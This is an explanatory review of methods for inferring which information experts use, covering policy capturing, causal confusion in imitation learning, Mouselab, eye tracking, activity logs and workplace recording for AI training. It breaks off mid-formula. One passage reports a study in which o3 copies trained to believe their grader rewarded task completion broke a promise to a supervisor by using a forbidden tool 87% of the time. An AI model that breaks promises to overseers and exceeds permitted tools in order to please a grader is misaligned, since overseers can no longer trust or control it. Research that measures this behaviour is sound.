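# Learning what information experts use from decision traces and post-decision feedback

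## Why do an expert's decisions not show what information the expert used?

Doctors, judges, engineers and other experts base their decisions on files, test results, images and conversations. Hospitals, courts and firms store many of these decisions, and researchers use them to study expert judgment and to train machine-learning systems to make similar decisions. But a stored decision contains only the facts of the case and the expert's choice, so researchers cannot tell from it which facts the choice depended on. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. It matters for machine learning because a system can reproduce an expert's choices from facts the expert did not use, and then fail when those facts are no longer correlated with the ones the expert did use.

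A cue is one item of information on which a decision could depend, such as a laboratory value or a line in a file. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to admit a patient with chest pain. The available information is every cue the doctor could have consulted, say forty items. The inspected information is the cues the doctor looked at, perhaps nine of the forty. The used information is the cues that would have changed the decision if they had been different. For example, if the doctor admitted the patient but would have sent them home had a blood test been normal, the doctor used the blood test. The relevant information is the cues on which a good decision should depend, whether or not this doctor used them. A doctor can read a cue and give it no weight, or give weight to a cue that has no bearing on the patient's outcome. Used information is the hardest of these to identify, because it depends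 on what the doctor would have decided about a slightly different patient, whom the doctor never saw.

Researchers have three kinds of record besides the decision itself. Logs record what the expert opened and for how long. They are part of a decision trace, the record of what an expert inspected, did and said while making a decision. In a counterfactual question, a researcher asks what the expert would have decided if a cue had been different or absent. In post-decision feedback, the expert or a reviewer says which cues mattered, what was wrong and what should change.

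### A constructed example

In a constructed example, a doctor admits a patient exactly when a certain laboratory value is high. The value is high in 500 of 1,000 past cases and low in the other 500. Of the patients with a high value, 95% came by ambulance, compared with 5% of those with a low value.

| | Came by ambulance | Came another way |
|---|---|---|
| High value (doctor admits all) | 475 | 25 |
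| Low value (doctor admits none) | 25 | 475 |

A model that predicts admission for exactly the patients who came by ambulance, using no other information, matches the doctor's decision in 475 + 475 = 950 cases. It would also match about 95% of the doctor's decisions in further cases from the same hospital, so an ordinary test on held-back data would not reveal that the model does not use the laboratory value. At a hospital where half of all patients come by ambulance regardless of their laboratory value, the model would match only half of the doctor's decisions, no better than chance.

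The 1,000 cases do contain evidence that the doctor did not decide by ambulance arrival, in the 50 where the two cues disagree. The doctor admitted all 25 patients with a high value who came another way, and none of the 25 with a low value who came by ambulance. An analyst who compares the two cues will find this. But such cases become rarer as the correlation grows. If the figures were 99.9% and 0.1%, the analyst could expect only one in 1,000, and it might be a clerical error. If the correlation were perfect, the two rules would always give the same decision, so no number of decisions could show which one the doctor used.

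Errors in the file make the problem worse well before that point. Suppose a clerk copies the laboratory value wrongly in 10% of cases, at random, while the doctor reads the original. The recorded value then matches the doctor's decision in about 900 cases, while the ambulance still matches in 950. A model given both cues predicts best by following the ambulance whenever they disagree, even though the doctor never considered the ambulance.

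### Policy capturing

The oldest systematic way to learn what information an expert uses is to write new cases for the expert to judge, rather than rely on cases as they arise. Policy capturing fits a statistical model to many of a person's decisions to estimate how much weight that person gives each cue. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, trace the name to Bottenberg and Christal in 1961 and much of the thinking to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In Brunswik's lens model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a defendant will abscond on bail, from cues that are only probabilistically related to it, such as age, offence and community ties. Researchers can then measure how strongly each cue is related to the outcome and, separately, to the judgment.

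The usual procedure starts with made-up cases in which the cues vary independently. In a factorial design every level of one cue meets every level of the others equally often, so that the correlations between cues are zero. The expert gives a judgment *J* on each case, and the researcher fits a regression for that expert alone:

*J* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ + *e*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the values of the cues, and *e* is the part of the judgment that the cues don't explain. The weight *b*₁ is the expected change in the judgment when the first cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This is close to the definition of used information, but it is an average over the cases and assumes that the cues' effects are linear and additive.

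Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, studied 28 general practitioners in Ireland. Each doctor received a booklet of 34 versions of one fictional patient with chronic back pain. The versions differed only in five cues, each on a scale from 1 to 100: mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and present pain. The doctors rated the severity of the case and the risk of future disability from 1 to 6. Regressions accounted for a median of 80% of the variance in a doctor's severity ratings and 74% of the variance in the ratings of future disability. Half the doctors gave present pain the greatest weight when they judged severity, and none gave motivation the greatest weight. For future disability, 39% of them weighted motivation most heavily. In judging severity, one doctor put 98% of the weight on pain, another put 90% on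 mobility, and a third spread the weight over all five cues. So two doctors given the same information can use different parts of it, and one doctor can use different parts for different questions.

Dwyer and colleagues report relative weights, which are standardised coefficients rescaled to add up to 100%. A standardised coefficient depends on how widely the cue varies in the set of cases, so a cue that hardly varies will look unimportant. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for using the raw coefficient instead, and tests the measures on 14 people who judged cases under three different patterns of correlation between the cues. The raw coefficients did not change significantly from one pattern to another, while simple correlations and standardised coefficients did. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest change in the raw coefficients, but the result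 is a reason not to treat a simple correlation as a measure of how much someone uses a cue.

Regression on real files has the same problem as the ambulance example. When two cues correlate at *r*, the sampling variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). The laboratory value and the ambulance correlate at 0.9, so the factor is about 5, and the analyst needs about five times as many decisions for the same precision. At 0.99 the factor is about 50, and at 1 the regression has no unique solution. Real files also contain dozens of correlated cues and omit some that the expert had.

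When cues are correlated, an expert's judgments can seem to depend on a cue the expert didn't use. This may have happened in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016), in which 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses judged whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The 25 cases came from real records, so Yang and Thompson knew which patients had gone on to intensive care, needed resuscitation or died, and could compare the cues participants used with the cues that predicted those outcomes. On paper cases, temperature had a median relative weight of 0.149 in participants' judgments, against 0.052 in the statistical model of outcomes. Level of consciousness had a weight of 0.245, against 0.301 in the model. These weights suggest that participants overused temperature and underused consciousness,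 but they came from simple correlations between each cue and the judgments. When Yang and Thompson predicted the pooled paper-case judgments from heart rate, respiration rate and consciousness, adding temperature did not improve the prediction. Temperature's weight may therefore reflect the use of other cues correlated with it.

Studies rarely compare decisions with outcomes. In *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008) reviewed 30 studies that used structured written cases to infer how much weight clinicians gave each piece of information. Only six compared the decisions with a guideline, patient data or a clinical study. The other 24 examined what information clinicians used, but not whether they should have used it.

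Made-up cases remove the correlation between cues, but a factorial design can produce patients or defendants who could not exist. Dhami and colleagues found that none of the factorial studies in Brunswik's own tradition had screened such cases out. Brunswik's deeper objection was that breaking the correlations may change the behaviour under study, because people learn which cues go together and replace one with another. For example, a judge who lacks information on a defendant's community ties may fall back on age. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 real résumés or profiles built from them, and they used the cues differently in the two forms. Policy capturing gives a sound answer about the cases in the study, but researchers need a separate check to learn whether it also holds on the ward or in the office, and they seldom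 make one.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Machine-learning researchers usually have the files but not the booklet. A model trained on the files will rely on whatever inputs predict the expert's choice. A model relies on an input if changing that input changes the model's output. A shortcut is an input that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the ambulance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case from radiology, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than the signs of the disease.

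A version of this problem arises in imitation learning, where a model learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two hypothetical models learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

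A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so in the recordings the brake light is a very good predictor of the next action. The light is an effect of braking, but nothing in the recordings marks it as one. Once the model drives, it never starts braking, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only when it brakes. De Haan and colleagues distinguish the probability of the expert's action given that the light happens to be on from the probability of that action if someone switches the light on and leaves the road as it is. The recordings yield only the first. With *n* cues, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of cues that could have influenced the expert, which is more than a million for 20 cues.

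De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and Atari games, using synthetic demonstrations rather than human ones. They added one piece of information to the input, the previous action. In the game Pong the models with the extra information predicted held-back demonstrations better and played worse. The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic driving simulator, where some models received the car's past positions and others did not:

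| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

An engineer who picked the model that better fit the expert's decisions would have picked the one that crashed more. Wang and colleagues did not set out to study causal confusion. The causal interpretation of their table comes from de Haan and colleagues, but it is consistent with the Pong result, where the added input was known.

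More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which models learned a goal from people's choices between pairs of robot behaviours. The models still relied on the wrong features after large numbers of comparisons. Intervention helps. De Haan and colleagues let the learner act, found the situations where candidate models disagreed most, and asked an expert what to do there.

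Current language models have the same problem, though the input is harder to see than a dashboard light. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. This is the same perfect correlation as in the constructed example. To break it, the researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty; in the other, the roles are reversed.

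The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish the job only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that late in the run, the copy with the task-rewarding grader broke its promise 87% of the time and the copy with the honesty-rewarding grader 9%. For a version from early in the run, the rates were 40% and 24%. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please one known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four test sets it failed to do so for the model trained to please users when the alternative was the grader. Even with that weakness, the gap of 78 percentage points is hard to attribute to anything but the change in the documents, and someone who saw only the good behaviour under the honesty-rewarding grader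 could not have detected this effect.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) states exact conditions under which some things about an expert can be learned from decisions alone. It considers a person who makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating a patient who is not having one, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack, given what the doctor observes, is *q*, treating has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *q*) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*q*. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever *q* is at least *c*. An analyst who can compute *q* for every patient can therefore learn *c* by finding the value of *q* at which the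 decisions switch from no to yes.

Locating that point requires hard cases, meaning patients near it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that log(2/δ)/(*p*ε) decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where *p* is roughly the density of cases around the threshold. If the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that *p* is 1, then 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At a tenth of that density, it takes 738. If every case is clear, with *q* always 0 or 1, no method can recover *c* from any number of decisions, because doctors with quite different thresholds would all treat the same patients.

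The result concerns how the expert trades off errors, and it assumes much of what an analyst would want to learn about the information the expert used. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst sees the same observation as the decision-maker and knows how observations and correct answers are distributed. They concede that this is rarely true in practice. They also consider a doctor who ignores some of the cues, when the analyst doesn't know which ones. The analyst can still recover *c*, but the proof needs a further technical condition, and the doctor must make the best use of the cues that he or she considers. The number of decisions in their bound then grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, and the analyst may have to work out which cues the doctor used before learning the trade-off.

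The estimate can be badly wrong if the doctor had information that no file contains. Suppose the probability of a heart attack is 0.2 based on the file, but the doctor can see that the patient is grey and sweating, estimates it at 0.7, and treats. The analyst infers that *c* is at most 0.2, when the decision shows only that it is at most 0.7, and so concludes that the doctor is much more worried about missing heart attacks than the decision supports.

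## How is what an expert looks at recorded?

An instrument that records what an expert looks at produces a list of timed events, each identifying something the expert opened, looked at or closed. A researcher can use this list to work out which of the forty items the doctor inspected, in what order and for how long, and which ones the doctor went back to. The instruments differ mainly in what they count as looking. Mouselab records which boxes the person opened with the mouse, an eye tracker records where the eye was pointing, and a hospital's access log records which screens someone loaded. None of these records shows whether the person used the cue.

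### Information boards and Mouselab

An information board is a grid with a column for each option and a row for each cue, or the other way round. Every cell is covered until the person uncovers it to read it. Mouselab is the computer version. For each cell a person opens, it records which cell it was and when it opened and closed. *Choice Quality as a Function of Decision Accuracy and Search Cost*, a study that used the software, reports that its timing resolution is in milliseconds.

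Small differences in the set-up determine what a researcher can measure. In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* (Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast, 2008), students in Lausanne chose between mobile phones in two experiments. In the first, with 37 students, a cell stayed open once a student had clicked on it, so the software recorded which cells students opened and in what order, but not how long they looked at each or whether they looked again. In the second, with 27 students, a cell stayed open only while the pointer was over it, so the researchers could also measure how long each cell was open and whether students reopened it.

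Mouselab is cheap because participants need only a computer and a mouse, and a web version lets them take part from home. In *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing*, 70 medical students and residents used it online to choose a prescription drug plan for an imaginary friend. Most of the effort goes into preparing the task. As *role of process data in the development and testing of process models* points out, Mouselab needs extensive structuring in advance, with limited content. The researcher must choose the cues beforehand, and participants may infer from the grid which ones matter. A chest X-ray is also much harder to fit into a grid than a drug plan.

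An open box is also an imperfect sign of attention. The pointer can rest on one box while the person thinks about another, and someone who remembers a value does not need to open its box again.

### Eye trackers

An eye tracker films the eye and calculates where it is pointing from the position of the pupil and the reflection of a light on the cornea. Software groups the measurements into fixations, short periods when the eye stays almost still. Each fixation is one event, with a position, a start time and a duration. The researcher then assigns the fixation to the cue that was at that position on the screen.

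In their second experiment, Reisen and colleagues used an eye tracker that took 1,250 measurements a second and was accurate to 0.25 degrees, or about 2 mm on a screen 50 cm away. They still made each cell 60 mm wide and 33 mm high so that students could not read neighbouring cells with their peripheral vision. Lines in a patient file are only a few millimetres apart, so a small error can assign a fixation to the wrong laboratory value. Fixation data also leave out anything the person sees in their peripheral vision.

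Participants find eye tracking easier than Mouselab and can't easily censor their eye movements, but eye tracking is more work for the researcher. Reisen and colleagues needed a chin rest and five to ten minutes of calibration for each student. They still had to exclude seven of the 27 students from nearly all the analyses of information search because of calibration problems they discovered afterwards. Some trackers now fit into a bar below an ordinary monitor, which makes recording outside a laboratory more practical.

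### Do people search differently when looking takes effort?

Moving a mouse takes longer than moving the eyes, and this changes how people search. The 27 students in Reisen and colleagues' second experiment made 12 choices with each instrument. The figures below are averages per choice; the last two rows leave out the seven students with calibration problems.

| | Mouselab | Eye tracking |
|---|---|---|
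| Time (seconds) | 36.73 | 20.41 |
| Different cells inspected | 15.45 | 16.73 |
| All inspections, including repeats | 22.35 | 41.83 |

The students looked at about the same number of cells with Mouselab as with eye tracking, but they made about 7 repeat inspections per choice with Mouselab, compared with 25 under eye tracking. Some of the 25 may be successive fixations on the same cell rather than returns to it. Reisen and colleagues concluded that the two methods differed only slightly, which is fair for which cues people inspect but harder to accept for dwell time and returns.

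In earlier comparisons that Reisen and colleagues review, people also returned to information more often with eye tracking. In 1977 van Raaij recorded the eye movements of 20 housewives as they chose between packets of coffee, and four months later gave the same women an information board. With the packets, they looked more than once at over half of the information they inspected, but they never went back to anything on the board. The use of packets and the four-month gap could explain part of this difference. Lohse and Johnson (1996) also found more returns with eye tracking, using apartment choices and gambles. With eye tracking, participants inspected a larger share of the information in van Raaij's study but a smaller share in Lohse and Johnson's.

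Hiding information can also make people worse at the task. In *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, people looked for a target among coloured shapes, either with the whole display visible or through a small window that they moved with the mouse or their eyes. Search was worse with a window, and worse with the mouse than with the eyes, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. For similar reasons, *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes* used eye tracking to follow up earlier Mouselab findings on gambles.

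These experiments test the effect of effort, but they can't isolate the effect of being recorded, because the researchers recorded people in every condition. A doctor who knows that someone will study the log might open the whole file to look thorough, and comparing two instruments would not reveal that.

### Browser and screen logs

Experts mostly work with ordinary software rather than grids, and researchers have been logging that work for at least two decades. *Glass Box* (Cowley, Nowell and Scholtz, 2005) describes a system that recorded intelligence analysts' computer work, including their keystrokes, the windows and files they opened, the web pages they visited and the text they copied. The system was meant to supply data to teams building software for analysts, and to evaluate that software. A record of copied text is more informative than a record of an opened file or page, because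 it connects a particular passage with the report the analyst was writing.

*SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for Chrome, Edge and similar browsers that records people as they search the open web in a laboratory study. The extension logs clicks, scrolling, typed text, tabs, search queries and the ranking of the results, and it saves copies of the search pages. Each event has a session number and a time in milliseconds. In the sample log, a person types a question about solar panels, the search event follows 0.94 seconds later, and the mouse moves two pixels left and one down 0.78 seconds after that.

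The extension also saves search engines' AI-generated summaries. People can read these without clicking, so a log of queries and clicks would not record what they read. None of the six older tools that He and colleagues compare with SearchLog captures these summaries.

SearchLog records the text under the pointer, but people often read one part of a page while the pointer is somewhere else. The extension doesn't work in Firefox or Safari, doesn't yet log conversations with separate chatbots such as ChatGPT, and needs an update whenever Google or Bing changes its layout. He and colleagues tested it in six scripted scenarios, such as searching in several tabs, and found that it recorded the expected events correctly. A tester carried out the scripts, so the result shows that the software works, but not how closely its measures match what participants read.

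### Access logs in hospital records

Hospital record systems log access mainly so that a hospital can find out who has looked at a patient's file. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data. An entry typically contains the user, the patient, the time, and the action or screen, such as "viewed laboratory results". The time is often accurate only to the second.

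These logs require no extra effort from the doctor, and they cover every patient and every shift, which no laboratory study can match. But one screen may display thirty laboratory values, and the log entry is the same whichever of them the doctor read. Many systems log when a doctor opens a screen but not when they close it. The log also omits paper notes, conversations with colleagues and anything the doctor notices at the bedside, such as a patient looking grey and sweaty.

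### From raw events to a table of cues

The following log is invented. The doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient with chest pain, using software that shows one item at a time. Each row combines two raw events, the opening and closing of an item, and gives their times in seconds from the start.

| Opened | Closed | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 6.2 | Triage note |
| 6.5 | 8.9 | Blood test |
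| 9.00 | 9.06 | Ambulance record |
| 9.4 | 17.4 | Heart tracing |
| 17.9 | 21.0 | Blood test |
| 21.3 | 66.3 | Medication list |
| 67.0 | 68.5 | Blood test |

The doctor admits the patient at 70.0 seconds.

The researcher subtracts each opening time from the closing time to get the length of the visit, then removes visits too short for reading. Reisen and colleagues discarded fixations under 100 milliseconds, and the same limit would remove the ambulance record, which the pointer crossed in 60 milliseconds. The researcher then adds up the visits to each cue, numbers the cues in the order the doctor first opened them, and counts every visit after the first as a return.

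| Cue | Order | Dwell time (seconds) | Share of total | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage note | 1 | 6.2 | 9% | 0 |
| Blood test | 2 | 7.0 | 11% | 2 |
| Heart tracing | 3 | 8.0 | 12% | 0 |
| Medication list | 4 | 45.0 | 68% | 0 |

The medication list would appear to have received most of the doctor's attention even if the doctor spent 41 of those 45 seconds on the telephone, without touching the mouse or keyboard. If the researcher removes that idle time, the list's share falls to 16% and the heart tracing comes first with 32%. But the same rule would also remove 41 seconds of careful reading, because a reader may not move the mouse either. The researcher therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the results and report it.

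An access log of the same session might record only openings, in whole seconds. The researcher would then have to measure each visit up to the next event, and would get 10 seconds for the blood test instead of 7.

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* used a web version of Mouselab to compare how long people looked at two kinds of information, the carbon and the bonus attached to each option. With *t* for total dwell time across the options, the measure is:

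(*t*_carbon − *t*_bonus) / (*t*_carbon + *t*_bonus)

The measure runs from −1, when someone looks only at the bonus, to +1, when they look only at carbon. For the invented doctor's blood test and heart tracing, it would be (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. It omits the order of visits and the two returns to the blood test, though those returns may be the most interesting thing in the log.

### Inferring mental steps from search logs

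Some researchers use language models to label recorded actions with what the person may have been thinking. In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) labelled about 533,000 events from web searches, the programming site Stack Overflow and the film-rating site MovieLens. Their six labels come from information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. One label means that the person is following a promising trail, another that the current results are unhelpful, and another that the person has given up on them. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose a label for each event, then OpenAI's GPT-4o to challenge the proposal and, in a separate step, make the final choice.

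To check the labels, three doctoral students independently labelled 500 sessions. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models matched the students' labels 92.4% of the time. However, Zerhoudi and Granitzer adjusted the prompts until they reached that figure and took the prompts' worked examples from the same 500 sessions, so accuracy on new sessions could well be lower. The students were also guessing from the log, and nobody asked the people who had done the searching. Zerhoudi and Granitzer call the labels inferences rather than measurements.

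Zerhoudi and Granitzer also tested whether the labels help to predict what people do next, such as whether they end the session. They trained one model with the labels and a control model with the same labels in shuffled order. On F1, a standard measure of accuracy, the model with the real labels scored higher in seven of 12 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three. The largest gain was 1.8% and the largest loss 2.2%. These differences are small and come from a single training run. The gains are also questionable because the language models were given the whole session when they labelled each event, so an early label could reflect what came later. This is weak evidence that the labels capture anything about a person's thinking beyond what is already in the clicks.

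### Recording people at work

AI developers want records of skilled work because finished documents leave out most of the steps. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, one proposal is for researchers to record their own work so that future models can learn to help with it. The edit history of a shared document already shows the order in which the writer added and deleted text. Screen recordings would add browsing and coding, and spoken commentary would add reasons. Neel Nanda, a researcher who has filmed himself at work, estimated that an hour of his normal work would take him 10 to 20% longer if he narrated it. Under the proposal, participation would be voluntary, and researchers might store their own recordings. Its stated risks are that constant recording could become an expectation and that a thief or a leaker could do more damage with such an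 archive.

Meta tried something similar with its employees and did not at first let them refuse. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told its US staff in April that new software would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and occasionally take screenshots. Meta said its models struggled with drop-down menus, keyboard shortcuts and the like, and needed real examples. Such recordings would teach a model how people operate a computer, not which facts a decision depended on. But Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, also wanted AI agents to learn from the moments when staff felt they had to step in, which is closer to post-decision feedback.

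Meta argued that the data would be used only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content. Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes that staff had also agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined. The objection is that they had agreed to security monitoring, not to the use of their data for training, and that consent means little when nobody can refuse. Some employees feared that the models would eventually replace them, and in May Meta cut 8,000 jobs. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that the company responded by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption.

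The safeguards then failed. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22 that Meta was pausing the programme because sensitive data had been visible across the company. The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Dagens PS's *Saurons öga*, a Swedish report, adds that Meta has since made participation voluntary. A company's promise about how it will use recordings does not protect anyone if the wrong people can open them. Removing names does not fully protect people either. In 2006, AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her queries.

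The law differs greatly between countries. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought European law would probably prohibit a programme like Meta's. In Sweden, an employer must be able to show that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, according to Dagens PS.

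Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the campaign group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators on October 27, 2026 about Scale AI's platform Outlier, where freelancers produce training data for AI companies. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Scale AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

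He and colleagues designed SearchLog for narrower recording. The researcher starts and stops each session, and the data stay on a local computer. They advise telling participants what the software collects and avoiding personal accounts and very private tasks. In a hospital, even the doctor's full consent would not be enough, because the screen also shows information about patients.

Recording can also change the work if managers act on the results. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist who reviewed patients' histories and blood tests and adjusted their medication. Her employer tracked the number and length of her appointments, and managers told her to spend less time with patients. If she complied, a log of her later appointments would partly reflect the managers' instruction rather than how much time she thought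 each patient needed.

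## Does looking at information mean using it?

A researcher who treats a log as a record of used information can make two errors. First, the researcher may count a cue that the expert inspected but did not use. For example, the doctor deciding about the patient with chest pain may open the medication list out of habit and admit the patient whatever it contains. Second, the researcher may miss a cue that the expert used without a recorded look. The doctor may have heard the blood result by telephone or seen it at the edge of the screen while reading something else. The doctor may also infer that a patient who takes metformin probably has diabetes.

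### What thirty family doctors opened, rated and used

In the second study of *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000), 30 family doctors made judgments about prescribing and selected the information they wanted to see. Their selections resembled their own ratings of how much each item influenced them, but not the pattern of use that the researchers estimated by policy capturing.

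Harries's (1995) doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. The doctors rated how likely they were to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug to each of 100 fictional patients. At first the screen showed only the names of 13 cues, such as cholesterol level, age, smoking and the patient's attitude to treatment. The doctor pressed a key to reveal a cue's value, which then stayed on the screen. The correlations between cues were at most 0.26, so the regressions could estimate each cue's weight separately.

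The typical doctor opened about 6.4 cues per case, but on average only four cues had a statistically significant weight in a doctor's judgments. The difference probably overstates how many opened cues went unused, because 100 cases are too few to detect a small weight.

About ten months earlier, the doctors had judged the same patients with all the information visible and had then rated the importance of each cue. Harries could therefore compare each doctor's rating of a cue, the share of cases in which the doctor opened it, and its regression weight. The comparison covers 19 doctors. It excludes ten whose weights seemed to have changed between the sessions and one whose judgments the regression described poorly.

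| Figures compared across the 13 cues | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rating and opening | 0.65 |
| Opening and weight | 0.59 |
| Rating and weight | 0.46 |

Doctors tended to give more weight to the cues they opened more often. The correlation was 0.59, so how often they opened a cue accounts for only about a third of the variation in weight (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

### When two records agree

A match between a doctor's log and the doctor's ratings does not establish that both are right. In Harries's study, the logs and ratings agreed better with each other than either did with the weights. Doctors may base their ratings on what they remember looking at, or both records may come from a belief about what a good doctor should consider. In either case, the rating is not an independent measurement of use. For example, a doctor who learned as a student that blood pressure matters may open it for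 every patient and rate it highly, even if it never changes a prescription.

A rough calculation shows how little the ratings add. Treating the three averages as if they came from one doctor, the correlation between rating and weight with opening held constant is:

(0.46 − 0.65 × 0.59) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.59²)) ≈ 0.12

The ratings were ten months older than the weights, which may have lowered this figure. When Harries compared the ratings with weights from the earlier session, the correlation was 0.55 instead of 0.46, and the same calculation gives 0.27.

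The order and extent of a search can also be a poor guide to how people combine information. Harries found almost no relation between how much a doctor's search varied and how far the judgments departed from a linear rule (partial correlation −0.12, not significant). This contradicts some researchers' assumption that people who open the same cues in every case weigh them all and add them up, while people whose search varies follow conditional rules. The search did show when doctors stopped looking. Twenty of the doctors opened more cues for patients to whom they were more likely to prescribe. Harries interprets this as doctors looking for a reason not to prescribe and deciding as soon as they found one.

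### What draws the eye

People also look at information because of where it is on the screen. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (Orquin, Lahm and Stojić, 2021) combined 122 effect sizes from studies of eye movements during decisions. The right-hand column comes from a check that uses only the most precise 10% of the estimates.

| Influence on attention | Correlation, all estimates | Most precise estimates |
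|---|---|---|
| Being the option finally chosen | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Central position | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Being a preferred option or attribute | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Larger surface | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Task instructions | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Visual salience | 0.13 | 0.24 |

In the most precise estimates, central position had a stronger influence than anything about the person's preferences or task. A doctor could therefore spend more time looking at a laboratory value in the middle of a screen than at one in the corner, even if they gave both the same weight. Researchers can control for this in a laboratory study by moving the cues from case to case, but they usually can't do that with a hospital's record system.

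Peripheral vision, which eye trackers do not record, can also affect a choice. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023), in *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, asked 50 adults to choose between pairs of foods. In one condition both foods stayed visible, and in the other each food appeared only while the participant was looking at its location. People tend to choose the food they look at more, but this bias was only about half as large when both foods stayed visible. The participants were evidently using information about a food they were not looking at.

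### Does attention shape a choice or follow it?

Dwell time would be better evidence of use if looking at something made it count for more. Psychologists have mostly tested this with choices between two options, such as snacks, rather than with cues in a file. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined experiments that controlled where people looked. If attention had no effect, people would have a 50% chance of choosing the option they were made to look at more.

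| What the researchers controlled | Chose the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3–56.0% |
| Location of the last look | 53.2% | 51.8–54.7% |
| Location of the first look | 50.7% | 49.7–51.6% |

Attention affects choice, but extra viewing time changes only about four choices in 100. Bhatnagar and Orquin also found signs of a small publication bias, and correcting for it slightly reduces the effects.

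A leading model of such choices implies a much larger effect. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and colleagues introduced in 2010, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. While the person looks at the left option, the evidence moves towards it at an average rate proportional to:

*v*_left − *θ* × *v*_right

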